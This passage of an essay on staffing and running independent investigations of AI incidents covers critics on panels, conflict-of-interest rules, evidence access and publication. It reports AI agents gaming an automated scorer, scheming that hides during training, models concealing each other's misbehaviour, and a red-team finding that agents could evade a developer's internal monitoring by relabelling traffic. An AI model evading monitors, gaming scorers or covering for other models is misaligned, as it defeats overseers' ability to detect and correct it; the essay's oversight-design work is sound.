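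Parts of the Gujarat reform would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign a team to each incident. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms to draw on in the first year, whereas only a handful of groups can analyse a frontier model's behaviour. But even a random choice among three groups would stop a developer from rewarding the most lenient one by inviting it back.

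Rechecking should be easier for AI than it was for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so the colleges could never measure exactly what the auditor had measured. A transcript stays the same, and a second team could analyse a random fifth of the transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams disagreed, readers would know that the finding depended on judgement. But the developer would have to let two outside teams see its data, and both teams might miss the same things if they had learned the same methods.

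Investigators could also repeat Murrie's experiment on their own AI assistants. METR had copies of an OpenAI model do most of its reading. A team working this way could give many copies the same transcripts, name the developer as the client in half of the instructions and the victim in the other half, and compare the summaries. This would take few resources compared with the rest of the analysis. If the summaries differed, the team could leave the client's name out of the instructions, although a model might still infer whose agents were in the transcripts.

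Disasters are too rare to provide good statistics on human investigators, but near misses are common enough. A regulator could randomly assign half of reported near misses to outside teams and the rest to the developers' own staff, then compare the causes each group identified. It should also record whether similar failures happened again, because a team that finds more faults hasn't necessarily found the right ones. The police and factory studies could count only what investigators reported.

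## Deciding whether outside critics and past dissenters should be members

After a serious AI incident, the best-informed candidates for a panel will include outside critics who predicted a failure of this kind and past dissenters who warned the company's managers. They know where the weak points were, but even those with no ties to the company may not be neutral, because the panel will have to judge whether their warnings were right. Governments have put such people on several major inquiries, and after the Fukushima nuclear accident other investigators were able to test these members' conclusions.

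### Brooksley Born and derivatives

In 1998 Brooksley Born headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates some US markets in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond price). She asked publicly whether the government should also regulate the derivatives that banks sold privately. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan opposed her, and for several months Congress barred her agency from acting. Born left in 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

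A decade later Born sat on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, where she questioned Greenspan as a witness and told him that the Fed had failed to prevent the crisis. The commission's majority concluded that derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and that the law of 2000 was a key turning point. Born therefore signed an official finding that she had been right in her dispute with Greenspan.

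That doesn't make the finding false. The insurer AIG had used derivatives to sell so much protection against mortgage losses that the government had to rescue it. Five other commissioners also agreed with Born, so the report would have passed by five votes to four even if she had abstained.

Born's fellow commissioner Peter Wallison gets less attention as a critic, though he had been warning about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since the 1990s. Like Born, he blamed what he had warned about. Born had to agree on a text with five colleagues, and it listed derivatives among many causes, while Wallison wrote alone and called housing policy the essential cause. A critic who needs other members' signatures will probably write a more cautious account than one who doesn't.

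### A remark to a student magazine

Iceland's Special Investigation Commission (Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis) had only three members, so losing one would have seriously weakened it. Parliament finished appointing them on 30 December 2008, less than three months after the country's big banks collapsed. Páll Hreinsson was a Supreme Court judge and Tryggvi Gunnarsson was parliament's ombudsman. Sigríður Benediktsdóttir, who taught at Yale, was the only economist.

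In March 2009 Benediktsdóttir told a Yale student magazine that she felt the collapse resulted from "extreme greed on the part of many" and "reckless complacency" by the institutions in charge of regulating the industry and keeping the financial system stable. The fullest account in English of what followed is *The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* (2023), which defends the prime minister and the other officials the commission later blamed. According to the book, Hreinsson and Gunnarsson asked her to withdraw, and she refused. The Speaker of parliament told the two men to decide the matter themselves. After a media campaign in her support, they ruled that she could stay because her remarks were general and named no institution.

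The officials' defenders find this implausible, and they have a point, because Iceland had one financial regulator and one central bank, so every Icelandic reader knew whom Benediktsdóttir meant. She also gave her opinions while she was a member, with most of the investigation still ahead, whereas Born had formed hers in an earlier job. A witness from the central bank could reasonably have wondered whether Benediktsdóttir still had an open mind.

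There is little sign that the remark distorted the result. Early in 2010 the commission warned 12 people that it might accuse them of negligence. They had only 10 or 11 days to reply, but after reading the replies the commission cleared some and dropped some charges against others. It finally accused seven, and JURIST's *Iceland parliament committee implicates former PM, bank chief in banking crisis* (2010) reported the finding as gross negligence. The two colleagues who had wanted Benediktsdóttir to leave reached the same conclusions she did. The Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) also put much of the blame on the banks, which had grown beyond their own control.

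In October 2011 the Central Bank of Iceland (2011) announced that it had hired Benediktsdóttir as a director. She was evidently not an enemy of the institution, but the bank had new leaders by then, so her hiring doesn't prove that she had treated the old ones fairly. She had also worked there for three summers as a young woman, which might have made her too kind to it.

The commission did very well to publish its decisions on the eligibility of members and staff in an appendix to its report, where readers could judge the reasoning for themselves. The procedure was weaker, because it made two people rule on a colleague with whom they would have to work for another year. When Iceland's parliament, the Althingi, passed a permanent law on such commissions in 2011, it again let the commission itself settle disputes over a member's ties. A judge with no part in the inquiry would be a better choice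 to settle them.

### The Fukushima critics and their theory

After an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, Japan's parliament set up a ten-member commission, NAIIC, the first independent commission in its history. Two members were prominent critics of nuclear plant safety. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could set off a nuclear disaster, and in 2006 resigned from a government committee because he thought its new earthquake rules for reactors were too weak. Mitsuhiko Tanaka had helped design one of Fukushima's reactor vessels in the 1970s before he left the industry and became a science writer.

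Two weeks after the explosion at the Unit 1 reactor, Tanaka began to argue that the earthquake had broken its pipes before the tsunami arrived. If he was right, every reactor in an earthquake zone was suspect, and building higher sea walls and moving generators uphill would not be enough to protect them.

The commission put Tanaka and Ishibashi jointly in charge of the working group that would investigate this. In *Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation*, Tanaka writes that everyone already knew what he believed, and that he worried he might have to judge his own belief in public, which "would not be a pleasant thing to do".

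His group found two pieces of evidence for the theory. TEPCO, which ran the plant, had said that the second, larger wave arrived at 15:35. Yoshinori Ito, a lawyer assisting the commission, noticed that this was when the wave passed a meter 1.5 kilometres offshore. The wave reached the plant at about 15:37, but an operator said that one of Unit 1's emergency generators had stopped by 15:36. The group also learned that no operator had heard Unit 1's pressure relief valves open, although operators at other reactors had heard theirs. A small leak from a cracked pipe might have kept the pressure down. The commission concluded only that it could not rule out such a leak.

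Japan's new nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, tested these claims in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). It found no plant data that indicated a leak between the earthquake and the tsunami. The commission had suggested that a small leak could drain tens of tons of coolant in about ten hours. The regulator calculated a maximum of 2.3 tons, from a reactor that held about 205 cubic metres. Newly supplied recordings showed that the generator's circuit had failed at about the time water flooded the building, and the regulator attributed the failure to a short circuit caused by the flood. A pressure reading from 5.4 hours after the earthquake suggested that the relief valves had been working.

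| Question | Parliament's commission | Government panel | TEPCO | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What cut Unit 1's emergency power? | Possibly not the tsunami, for one of its two systems | The tsunami | The tsunami | The tsunami |
| Did the earthquake cause a leak at Unit 1? | Could not rule out a small one | Found no sign of serious damage | Found no sign of serious damage | No sign of one, and any leak was too small to melt the core |
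| Could TEPCO have prepared better? | Yes, but it and the regulators put off the work | Yes | Not for a tsunami of this size | TEPCO conceded in October 2012 that it could have |

The theory was therefore probably wrong, at least as an explanation of the meltdown. In 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency also found no indication that the shaking had affected the plant's main safety features. Some doubt remains because nobody could inspect the pipes inside the reactor's containment. The regulator asked for the operators' testimony to the commission, but parliament's library, which held the records, refused to release it.

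Yet the critics, because they were suspicious, found something the other investigators had missed. TEPCO admitted in writing that its published time was the one at the offshore meter, and then repeated that time in its final report. The two critics' presence didn't spoil the commission's main conclusion. The chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in the English summary of the NAIIC report. According to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), the commission rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and found that the company and its regulators had deliberately postponed safety measures. TEPCO later largely accepted this view.

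The commission's mistake was how it divided the work. Each of its first three working groups had two joint heads, so it could easily have paired Tanaka with a sceptic, but it paired him with the other member most inclined to suspect the earthquake. Tanaka adds that the groups had little contact with one another and that no member was a current expert on nuclear plants; he had left the industry 35 years earlier. So nobody else on the commission was well placed to tell the two men they were wrong.

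### Feynman, Boisjoly and Vaughan

The physicist Richard Feynman was an outsider with no history of criticising NASA when he joined the presidential commission on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. At a televised hearing, he dipped a piece of rubber seal in iced water to show that it lost its springiness in the cold.

Insiders had pointed Feynman toward the seals. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, quietly passed data on them to another member, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna. Kutyna then gave Feynman a hint, so that nobody could trace the information to Ride. She knew the data was important but had a career at NASA to protect. Feynman could discuss the problem on television because his career didn't depend on NASA.

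Feynman also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right. He threatened to take his name off the report unless the commission printed his analysis, and it appeared as an appendix under his name. This let him publish his views without the other commissioners having to agree, and readers could see which opinions were his alone.

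Roger Boisjoly dissented before the Challenger disaster while working for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned in a memo that the seals could fail and kill the crew, and at a meeting the night before, he argued against launching. He could not reasonably have served on the commission that investigated the disaster, because it had to decide whether his managers had dealt properly with his warning. As a witness, he could hand over the memo and describe the meeting, and the members could compare his account with the managers'.

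Because of his testimony, Boisjoly's company shut him out of the work on redesigning the seals, and he soon left. The commission's chairman publicly rebuked the company for its treatment of him and of his colleague Allan McDonald, who had also spoken out. Unlike a commissioner, who can usually return to another career when an inquiry ends, a witness may have to go back to working for the managers he has just contradicted.

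The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to the subject later, as a researcher, and spent years studying the records of the *Challenger* decision. In a 1996 book, she argued that managers had followed the rules and had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal because earlier flights had survived them. She rejected the popular story that they had knowingly broken the rules to launch on time. After the loss of *Columbia*, she testified to the investigation board and then helped write the chapter of its report that compared the two accidents.

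Like Tanaka, Vaughan had a theory to defend, and she might have been too ready to find the causes of *Challenger* in other accidents. But she had developed her theory from a different accident and published it, so others could criticize it. The board's members, who had no stake in her book, decided whether the theory fitted *Columbia*.

### Real dissenters and people playing the part

A panel that wants disagreement without a committed critic could ask a member to play devil's advocate, but psychologists have found that real disagreement usually works better.

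In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth describes one of her experiments, in which groups of four considered how much to pay an injured person, communicating only by computer. All favoured a low figure of under $150,000. Some then read arguments for a high figure from a person who seemed to believe them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the real dissenter thought about both sides, while the others mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

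*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment in full. The experiment counted the solutions that people proposed to a management problem. Only real dissent increased the number and quality of solutions. Most surprisingly, a devil's advocate who was known to believe her argument used the same words as the real dissenter but had no measurable effect, because the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

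If that result carries over to investigations, a panel shouldn't have a seat labelled for critics, because the other members might assume that whoever held it was objecting only because the role required it, and stop listening. It would be better to appoint a critic on the same terms as everyone else.

Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, but an investigation needs correct answers. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether groups chose correctly. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best. In most groups, the researchers split the information among the members so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. In an investigation, too, the security specialist, the lawyer and the engineer often each hold part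 of the explanation.

| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who was right helped most. A mistaken one also made success more likely, though that difference was only just statistically significant. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. At Fukushima, too, a theory that was probably wrong led investigators to check TEPCO's times.

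Groups with a lone dissenter chose correctly about as often (44% of the time) as groups in which all three members disagreed (43%), so a panel may gain little from a second or third critic.

Other studies suggest that devil's advocates are more useful. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting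 money into a losing choice. A panel that can't find a suitable critic should probably still assign someone to argue the other side.

Real disagreement doesn't always help either. In the 1985 experiment that began this line of research, groups with two opposed camps chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed beforehand. The participants had learned their theory only an hour earlier and had nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas Tanaka had been defending his in books, magazines and lectures.

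### The argument for seating critics

One argument for putting critics on a panel is that they know where to look. Born knew which officials had blocked regulation in 1998, and Tanaka's group knew that a two-minute gap was worth investigating. But critics usually have commitments too, and someone who has staked a reputation on one explanation will notice evidence for it more readily than evidence against it. The Fukushima commission experienced both the benefit and the harm. It could have kept most of the benefit by letting Tanaka say what to examine and having someone else decide what the results meant.

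A second claim is that critics stop a panel from settling too early on a comfortable answer. The experiments support this fairly well, but in real life a dissenter may hold out for bad reasons, including a personal grudge. Gunnarsson, the Icelandic ombudsman, quarrelled publicly in 2004 with David Oddsson, then prime minister. Six years later he helped write a report that accused Oddsson, by then a former central bank governor, of negligence. Nothing shows that the quarrel influenced him, and the commission accused six other people too, but Oddsson's supporters have kept raising the quarrel.

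Past dissenters who hold a grudge usually hold it against a person, so they may be quite reliable about why a system failed but much less reliable about the manager who ignored them. A panel could let such a member work on the technical causes and withdraw when the others discuss that manager's conduct.

Critics are also supposed to make the findings believable to people who distrust the company. The public has good reason to accept a report that clears a developer of the worst accusations if a well-known critic signs it. But the company's supporters can dismiss a harsh report as what the critic always said. More than a decade after the Icelandic report, *The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* still used Benediktsdóttir's remark to argue that the whole report was tainted. A critic's signature is most persuasive when the findings go against what the critic expected, which nobody can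 arrange in advance.

The company may also stop cooperating. In early 2012 TEPCO told Tanaka, who wanted to inspect equipment in the Unit 1 building, that it was dark inside. The commission cancelled the visit, and its report had to say that it could not confirm where a water leak on the fourth floor had come from because nobody could go in to look. A year later it emerged that the building had had enough light. Lawyers appointed by TEPCO concluded that an employee had made a mistake and had not meant to deceive anyone.

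A panel with legal powers can demand access, but a commissioned outside review depends on the company's goodwill, and the company can exclude its critics. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted Ajeya Cotra, who had argued in a 2022 essay that the usual way of training powerful AI would probably lead to AI systems taking control from people. She and her colleagues at METR nevertheless attributed the attack mainly to a mundane attempt to fool an automated scorer, which suggests they could put a strong prior view aside. But Cotra had criticised the direction of the whole field, and a company might be less willing to admit someone who had criticised its own managers by name.

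### Apparent bias

Courts treat a strong enough appearance of bias as a reason for a judge to step aside, even if the judge would have been fair. In England, under the House of Lords' 2001 decision in *Porter v Magill*, a judge must step aside if a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". In the United States, federal judges must withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

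American courts are much more lenient about prior opinions when officials make general rules. A challenger normally has to show that the official has an "unalterably closed mind" on the matter, because people who make policy are expected to arrive with opinions. An incident investigation falls between a trial and policymaking. A safety board that does not assign blame can tolerate more prior opinion than a commission like Iceland's, which accused named people of negligence and gave them less than two weeks to answer.

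Under the English standard, Born would probably have survived a challenge. She had taken a position on a policy ten years before the crisis, which is different from deciding what caused the crisis. The challenge to Tanaka would have been stronger, because he had publicly answered the question his group was about to investigate. Benediktsdóttir's remark was vaguer than his, but she made it after her appointment, which an observer would probably find harder to excuse.

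The test should apply equally to an industry's friends and its critics. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal decided several challenges together in *Locabail*, using a slightly older version of the test. It ordered a retrial of an injury claim because the part-time judge had written articles that were sharply critical of insurance companies. It rejected a challenge to another part-time judge, whose law firm was acting for a client against the husband of a woman in the case. The court reasoned sensibly that this judge had not known about the firm's case. The two rulings show how a published opinion can be easier to attack than a business tie that nobody has noticed, though they can't prove a double standard.

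Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 bars ministers from appointing anyone with a direct interest in the subject or a close association with an interested party, unless the appointment could not reasonably be seen as affecting the panel's impartiality. This rule fairly clearly covers people with close ties to the industry under investigation, but it does not specifically address people who have only criticised that industry.

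Favourable opinions tend to go unnoticed. In Iceland, the formal challenge concerned Benediktsdóttir's statements, although all three members had relatives or former relatives who had worked for a bank or the regulator. At the Federal Reserve, Michelle Bowman had publicly stated her view of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, but she didn't have to defend that view before the firm she had hired could review the collapse.

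Whoever appoints an AI panel could test an objection to a candidate's past statements by imagining that the candidate had said the opposite. Suppose someone objects to appointing a professor because she once called a developer's safeguards reckless. The appointing authority should ask whether it would also object to a professor who had called the same safeguards excellent. If it wouldn't, the objection is to her criticism rather than to bias.

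### People who have left AI companies

Many dissenters have left AI companies, and the terms of their departure can affect what they are free to say. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the arrangement became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

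A former employee who is still bound by a promise not to disparage the company can't properly sit on a panel investigating it, since the report may well have to criticize the company. A subpoena can generally overcome this problem for a witness, but members aren't subpoenaed. The appointing authority would need a written release from the company before making the appointment, and a refusal would be worth publishing.

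A former employee who warned about safety still has a financial interest in the company's success if she holds its shares, even though people tend to think of her as hostile to it. That interest doesn't cancel out any hostility. She might be hard on the manager who overruled her and gentle about a fault that would force the company to withdraw its main product. Shares in a private company are also difficult to sell without its help, so the company keeps some influence over her after she has left.

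Many dissenters go to work for a rival. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024, publicly complaining that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Investigators would want his opinion of OpenAI's safety work, but as a voting member he would be judging his new employer's main competitor.

Others become outside critics with their own theories. Kokotajlo later led *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems that don't share human goals escape control. If he sat on a panel about the Hugging Face breach, he would be in much the same position as Tanaka. He would probably ask better questions than most members about what the agents were trying to do, but someone else should decide whether the answers confirmed his forecast.

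Researchers who move from a laboratory to METR or a similar group are easier cases. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. These researchers understand how companies train and test models, and their new employer doesn't sell a competing product. But they did not necessarily leave in dissent. Someone who left on good terms may still have friends on the team under investigation, so an appointing authority that wanted a critic might unknowingly choose a sympathiser.

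### Five roles for a critic

Membership is only one way to use what a critic knows, and often it isn't the best one.

| Role | What the critic can contribute | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Helps choose the questions and can refuse to sign | Ends up judging their own prediction |
| Staff investigator | Searches the evidence directly | Chooses what the members see, and the members can dismiss them |
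| Adviser | Explains a theory and suggests tests of it | The panel may ignore the advice without saying so |
| Witness | Gives first-hand evidence, which others can question | Risks retaliation and has no say in the conclusions |
| Reviewer of the draft | Finds gaps and weak reasoning | Arrives too late to collect missing evidence |

Critics can serve well as staff, even though staff are less prominent than members. Ito, who spotted the discrepancy in the tsunami times, was not a member of the Fukushima commission. Staff are also easier to reassign than members. The Icelandic commission, Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis, kept employees who had worked for a financial firm away from the investigation of that firm. But staff have little job security. Tanaka recalls that the Fukushima commission abruptly ended the contract of a staff member who had described its investigation methods in a lecture, not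 thinking they were secret.

Advisers have the most influence when their advice is public. Iceland's commission printed papers by outside experts as signed appendices, including one on the failed banks by the American economist Mark Flannery. An AI panel could print a critic's theory of the incident in the same way, with the panel's reply next to it. If the panel had tested and rejected the theory, readers would learn why.

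Anyone who gave or overruled a warning that the panel is investigating should be a witness rather than a panel member. For example, an engineer who objected to restarting a test and the manager who overruled the objection can both tell the panel what happened, but neither should vote on who was right. The panel could still show the engineer a draft to check whether it had understood the warning.

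A critic from outside the company can reasonably have a vote on a panel of five or more, where the others can outvote them. The panel should have a member who doubts the critic's theory test it, and should let the critic publish a separate statement, as Feynman did. On a panel of three, like Iceland's, one committed member has far more weight, and a critic would be more useful as a reviewer. The reviewer should see the draft while the investigators can still ask for more evidence, and should be free to publish any important suggestion that the panel rejects.

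## Writing the rules on conflicts of interest, access and publication

Whoever sets up an investigation should write its rules before anyone has seen much of the evidence, when neither the company nor the panel knows whom a particular rule will hurt. Once an embarrassing log has turned up, people will argue about access and wording according to how they want that log handled.

### Screening candidates for ties

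The appointing authority should first ask every candidate for a written list of ties. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, required staff who investigated grants to provide such a list and update it at least once a year. They listed family members, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supported them financially, wherever these overlapped with their work. Candidates for a panel on an AI incident should also list shares, grants and consulting fees. They should disclose undocumented interests too, such as hopes of a job at the developer or early access to its next model.

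The authority can check the lists by asking the developer to search its records for payments to the candidates. People forget a speaker's fee from three years ago, but it will be in the developer's accounts.

The authority can publish a tie and leave the member in place, ask the member to withdraw from questions the tie affects, delay the appointment until the tie is old, or keep the person off the panel. Publishing the tie is the easiest remedy, but it is weak on its own. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers gave worse advice when their listeners knew about the conflict.

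| Tie to the developer | Starting point | Reason to be stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options | Sell them or stay off the panel | None needed; shares in a direct rival call for the same rule |
| Recent job | A year's wait | The person built or approved the system that failed |
| Consulting | End the work, then wait a year | The advice concerned the system that failed |
| Research grant | Disclosure | The developer pays it directly, or renewal falls due during the investigation |
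| Close friend or relative on the staff | Recusal from questions about that person's work | The friend or relative is a senior manager or a central witness |
| Hope of a job | A promise not to take one for a year after the report | The member is already in talks |
| Hope of future access | Disclosure, plus a guarantee of access from the developer | The member's employer could not operate without it |

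The rule on shares should be the strictest because a harsh report could directly cost the member money, and because the member can usually remove the conflict by selling. A small holding through an index fund is too diluted to matter. If the shares are in a private company and the member can't sell them, the only remedy is to exclude the member.

A one-year wait has precedents in the United States. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year, and a senior bank examiner must wait a year before joining a bank she examined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar waits for people who assess AI developers from the inside. But knowledge goes out of date faster in AI than in banking, and an engineer who left a developer three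 years ago may never have seen the training methods that caused the incident. A short wait for most former staff, with permanent exclusion for those who worked on the failed system, loses less knowledge than a long wait for everybody.

### A small field with shared donors

Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has had a connection with a frontier developer, because so few people have the expertise. In *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund*, the managers of a charitable fund in a similarly small field reached the same view about their own ties. They expected to give much of their money to people and organisations they already had a relationship with, so they proposed to disclose nearly every relevant tie and rarely step aside. That approach may suit a fund, because its donors can give their money elsewhere, but the victims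 of an AI incident can't choose a different panel.

METR has gone further than most to limit its ties to AI companies. It has taken no funding from them apart from free model use, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It also competes with the companies for staff, so some of its researchers could presumably earn far more by moving to a company they have just assessed.

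As METR summarises it, the donation rule covers developers' employees but not their shareholders. METR's supporters include people at the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is no sign that any donor has asked METR for a favour. But the rule would allow a large gift from an Anthropic shareholder, which is a greater conflict of interest than the small gift from an OpenAI engineer that it turns away. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, so METR would be a poor choice to lead an inquiry into the tests in which the institute lost control of its agents.

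The firms that developers have invited in have ties of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and so owns part of it. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its own evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is big enough to survive without that partnership, so it may not count as dependent, but the people there who sell Claude would probably not welcome a damning report from their colleagues.

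The United Nations has run into the same problem. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which was better than denying them, but only after a newspaper had found the ties. The same facts would have drawn much less attention if the UN had published them alongside the members' names.

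The rules should treat a donor's shares in an AI company as a more distant tie than shares the member owns. Wealthy early investors in AI companies have paid for a good deal of the research on AI safety, so barring everyone who has taken their money would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. A better test is whether the donor could hurt the member during the inquiry. A donor has a great deal of power over a member whose whole salary comes from a grant that is up for renewal a month before the report is due, but little over one whose laboratory gets a tenth of its funding from a grant with three more years to run. A donor might also prefer a severe report to a lenient one, for example if they own part of Anthropic and the inquiry is about OpenAI.

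The US National Academies, which appoint expert committees to advise the government, have a procedure worth copying. They publish the names of proposed members and take comments from the public for 20 days. By law, they may appoint someone with a conflict of interest only if they judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it promptly. Google could have benefited from a comment period in 2019, when it set up an outside council on AI. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, recounts that people objected so strongly to some of the members that Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. An incident panel can't leave evidence unsecured for 20 days, but its staff could start securing records during the comment period.

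### A scope that investigators can widen

The terms of reference should start from the incident and let the investigators follow its causes into earlier months, training or management. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. For an incident, somebody other than the developer, most obviously the appointing authority, should decide whether that reason is good enough.

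Outside evaluators disagree about what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that those claims are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should form their own hypotheses and gather new evidence, as scientists do. Her approach suits incident investigations better. After a failure, the company's most important claim is its explanation of what went wrong, and a panel that tests only this explanation lets the company decide what the panel investigates.

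Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers (who work on making models behave as intended). This standard is high for routine assessments but may be too low for an investigation, because a company's risk staff don't necessarily see board minutes or the messages in which managers discussed a warning. The panel should have at least as much access as the company's own incident investigators, including access to anything the company's lawyers have collected.

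METR's first stay inside a developer showed how much direct access can add. In March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, and a panel that had only read Anthropic's documents would probably have missed this one.

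### Preserving the records and running the model

An order to preserve evidence should go out on the first day, before the authority has chosen the members. It should suspend automatic deletion and cover agents' transcripts, monitoring records, staff messages about the system, the code that graded the model's work and the exact version of the model involved. It should also cover versions saved during training, because an investigator with only the finished model might find no trace of scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions). Charnock and colleagues cite research by Apollo which found that a model's scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view.

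The panel also needs the power to run the model. Anthropic initially believed that its newest model had stopped attacking of its own accord, but reruns showed otherwise. METR could not question the main OpenAI model. A developer may reasonably refuse to hand over a dangerous model, but it can keep an encrypted copy and run it in a sealed environment while the investigators choose the tests and watch. The terms should require the developer to switch off customer safeguards that would interfere with the tests, and to let the investigators process text as fast as its own researchers can.

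Investigators who use AI to read the records should choose a model that the developer under investigation did not make. Anthropic has acknowledged a related danger in training, that one of its models might help another conceal misbehaviour instead of marking it down. A rival's model avoids this problem but gives the rival a role in the investigation. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be the best compromise, because the panel can run it on its own machines without any company seeing the transcripts. It may well be weaker than the newest commercial models, so the panel should test it first. Staff could hide a hundred doctored transcripts among the real ones and count how many the model flags. People should also read a random sample, including transcripts in which the model found nothing.

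### Staff interviews and enough time

Employees know things that nobody wrote down, but they may be afraid to tell an outsider. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. The panel should therefore choose whom to interview without relying only on managers' suggestions, and should keep managers and company lawyers out of the room. If an employee wants her own lawyer, the company should pay for one. Before the first interview, the company should release current and former staff in writing from any promise that would restrict what they can tell the panel.

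A promise not to punish witnesses is hard to enforce, because a company can give another reason for passing someone over for promotion. It would help if the panel kept a contact point where witnesses could report reprisals for a year or so after its report, and if it had the right to publish what it learned. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar role for a company's ethics board, but warn that it works only if employees know about the board and trust it.

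The investigators need protection too. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and a clause that preserves any whistleblower rights the evaluators have. These terms bind only the developer, so a prosecutor or an injured customer could still demand the investigators' notes, and witnesses should know this before they talk.

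It would be better to agree in advance on what investigators must finish before they leave than to set a fixed deadline. A deadline helps the developer plan, but nobody knows at the start how long an investigation should take. METR planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. One condition for finishing might be that the investigators can trace 95 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose full transcripts they hold. The appointing authority should have the power to extend the work, so that the developer can't end it by waiting.

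Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be on site all the time. A resident team could start on an incident within hours and would already know the systems. But it would also know the people, and the factory auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations. The residents could instead secure the evidence and explain the systems, while a separate team decides what went wrong. Much depends on how many qualified people there are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments in early 2026 fell short of the standard of older industries.

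### Who has the last word on publication

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are useful for comparing publication terms because the company and the reviewer stayed the same while the terms changed.

| Terms | Example | What the developer may do | What readers can learn |
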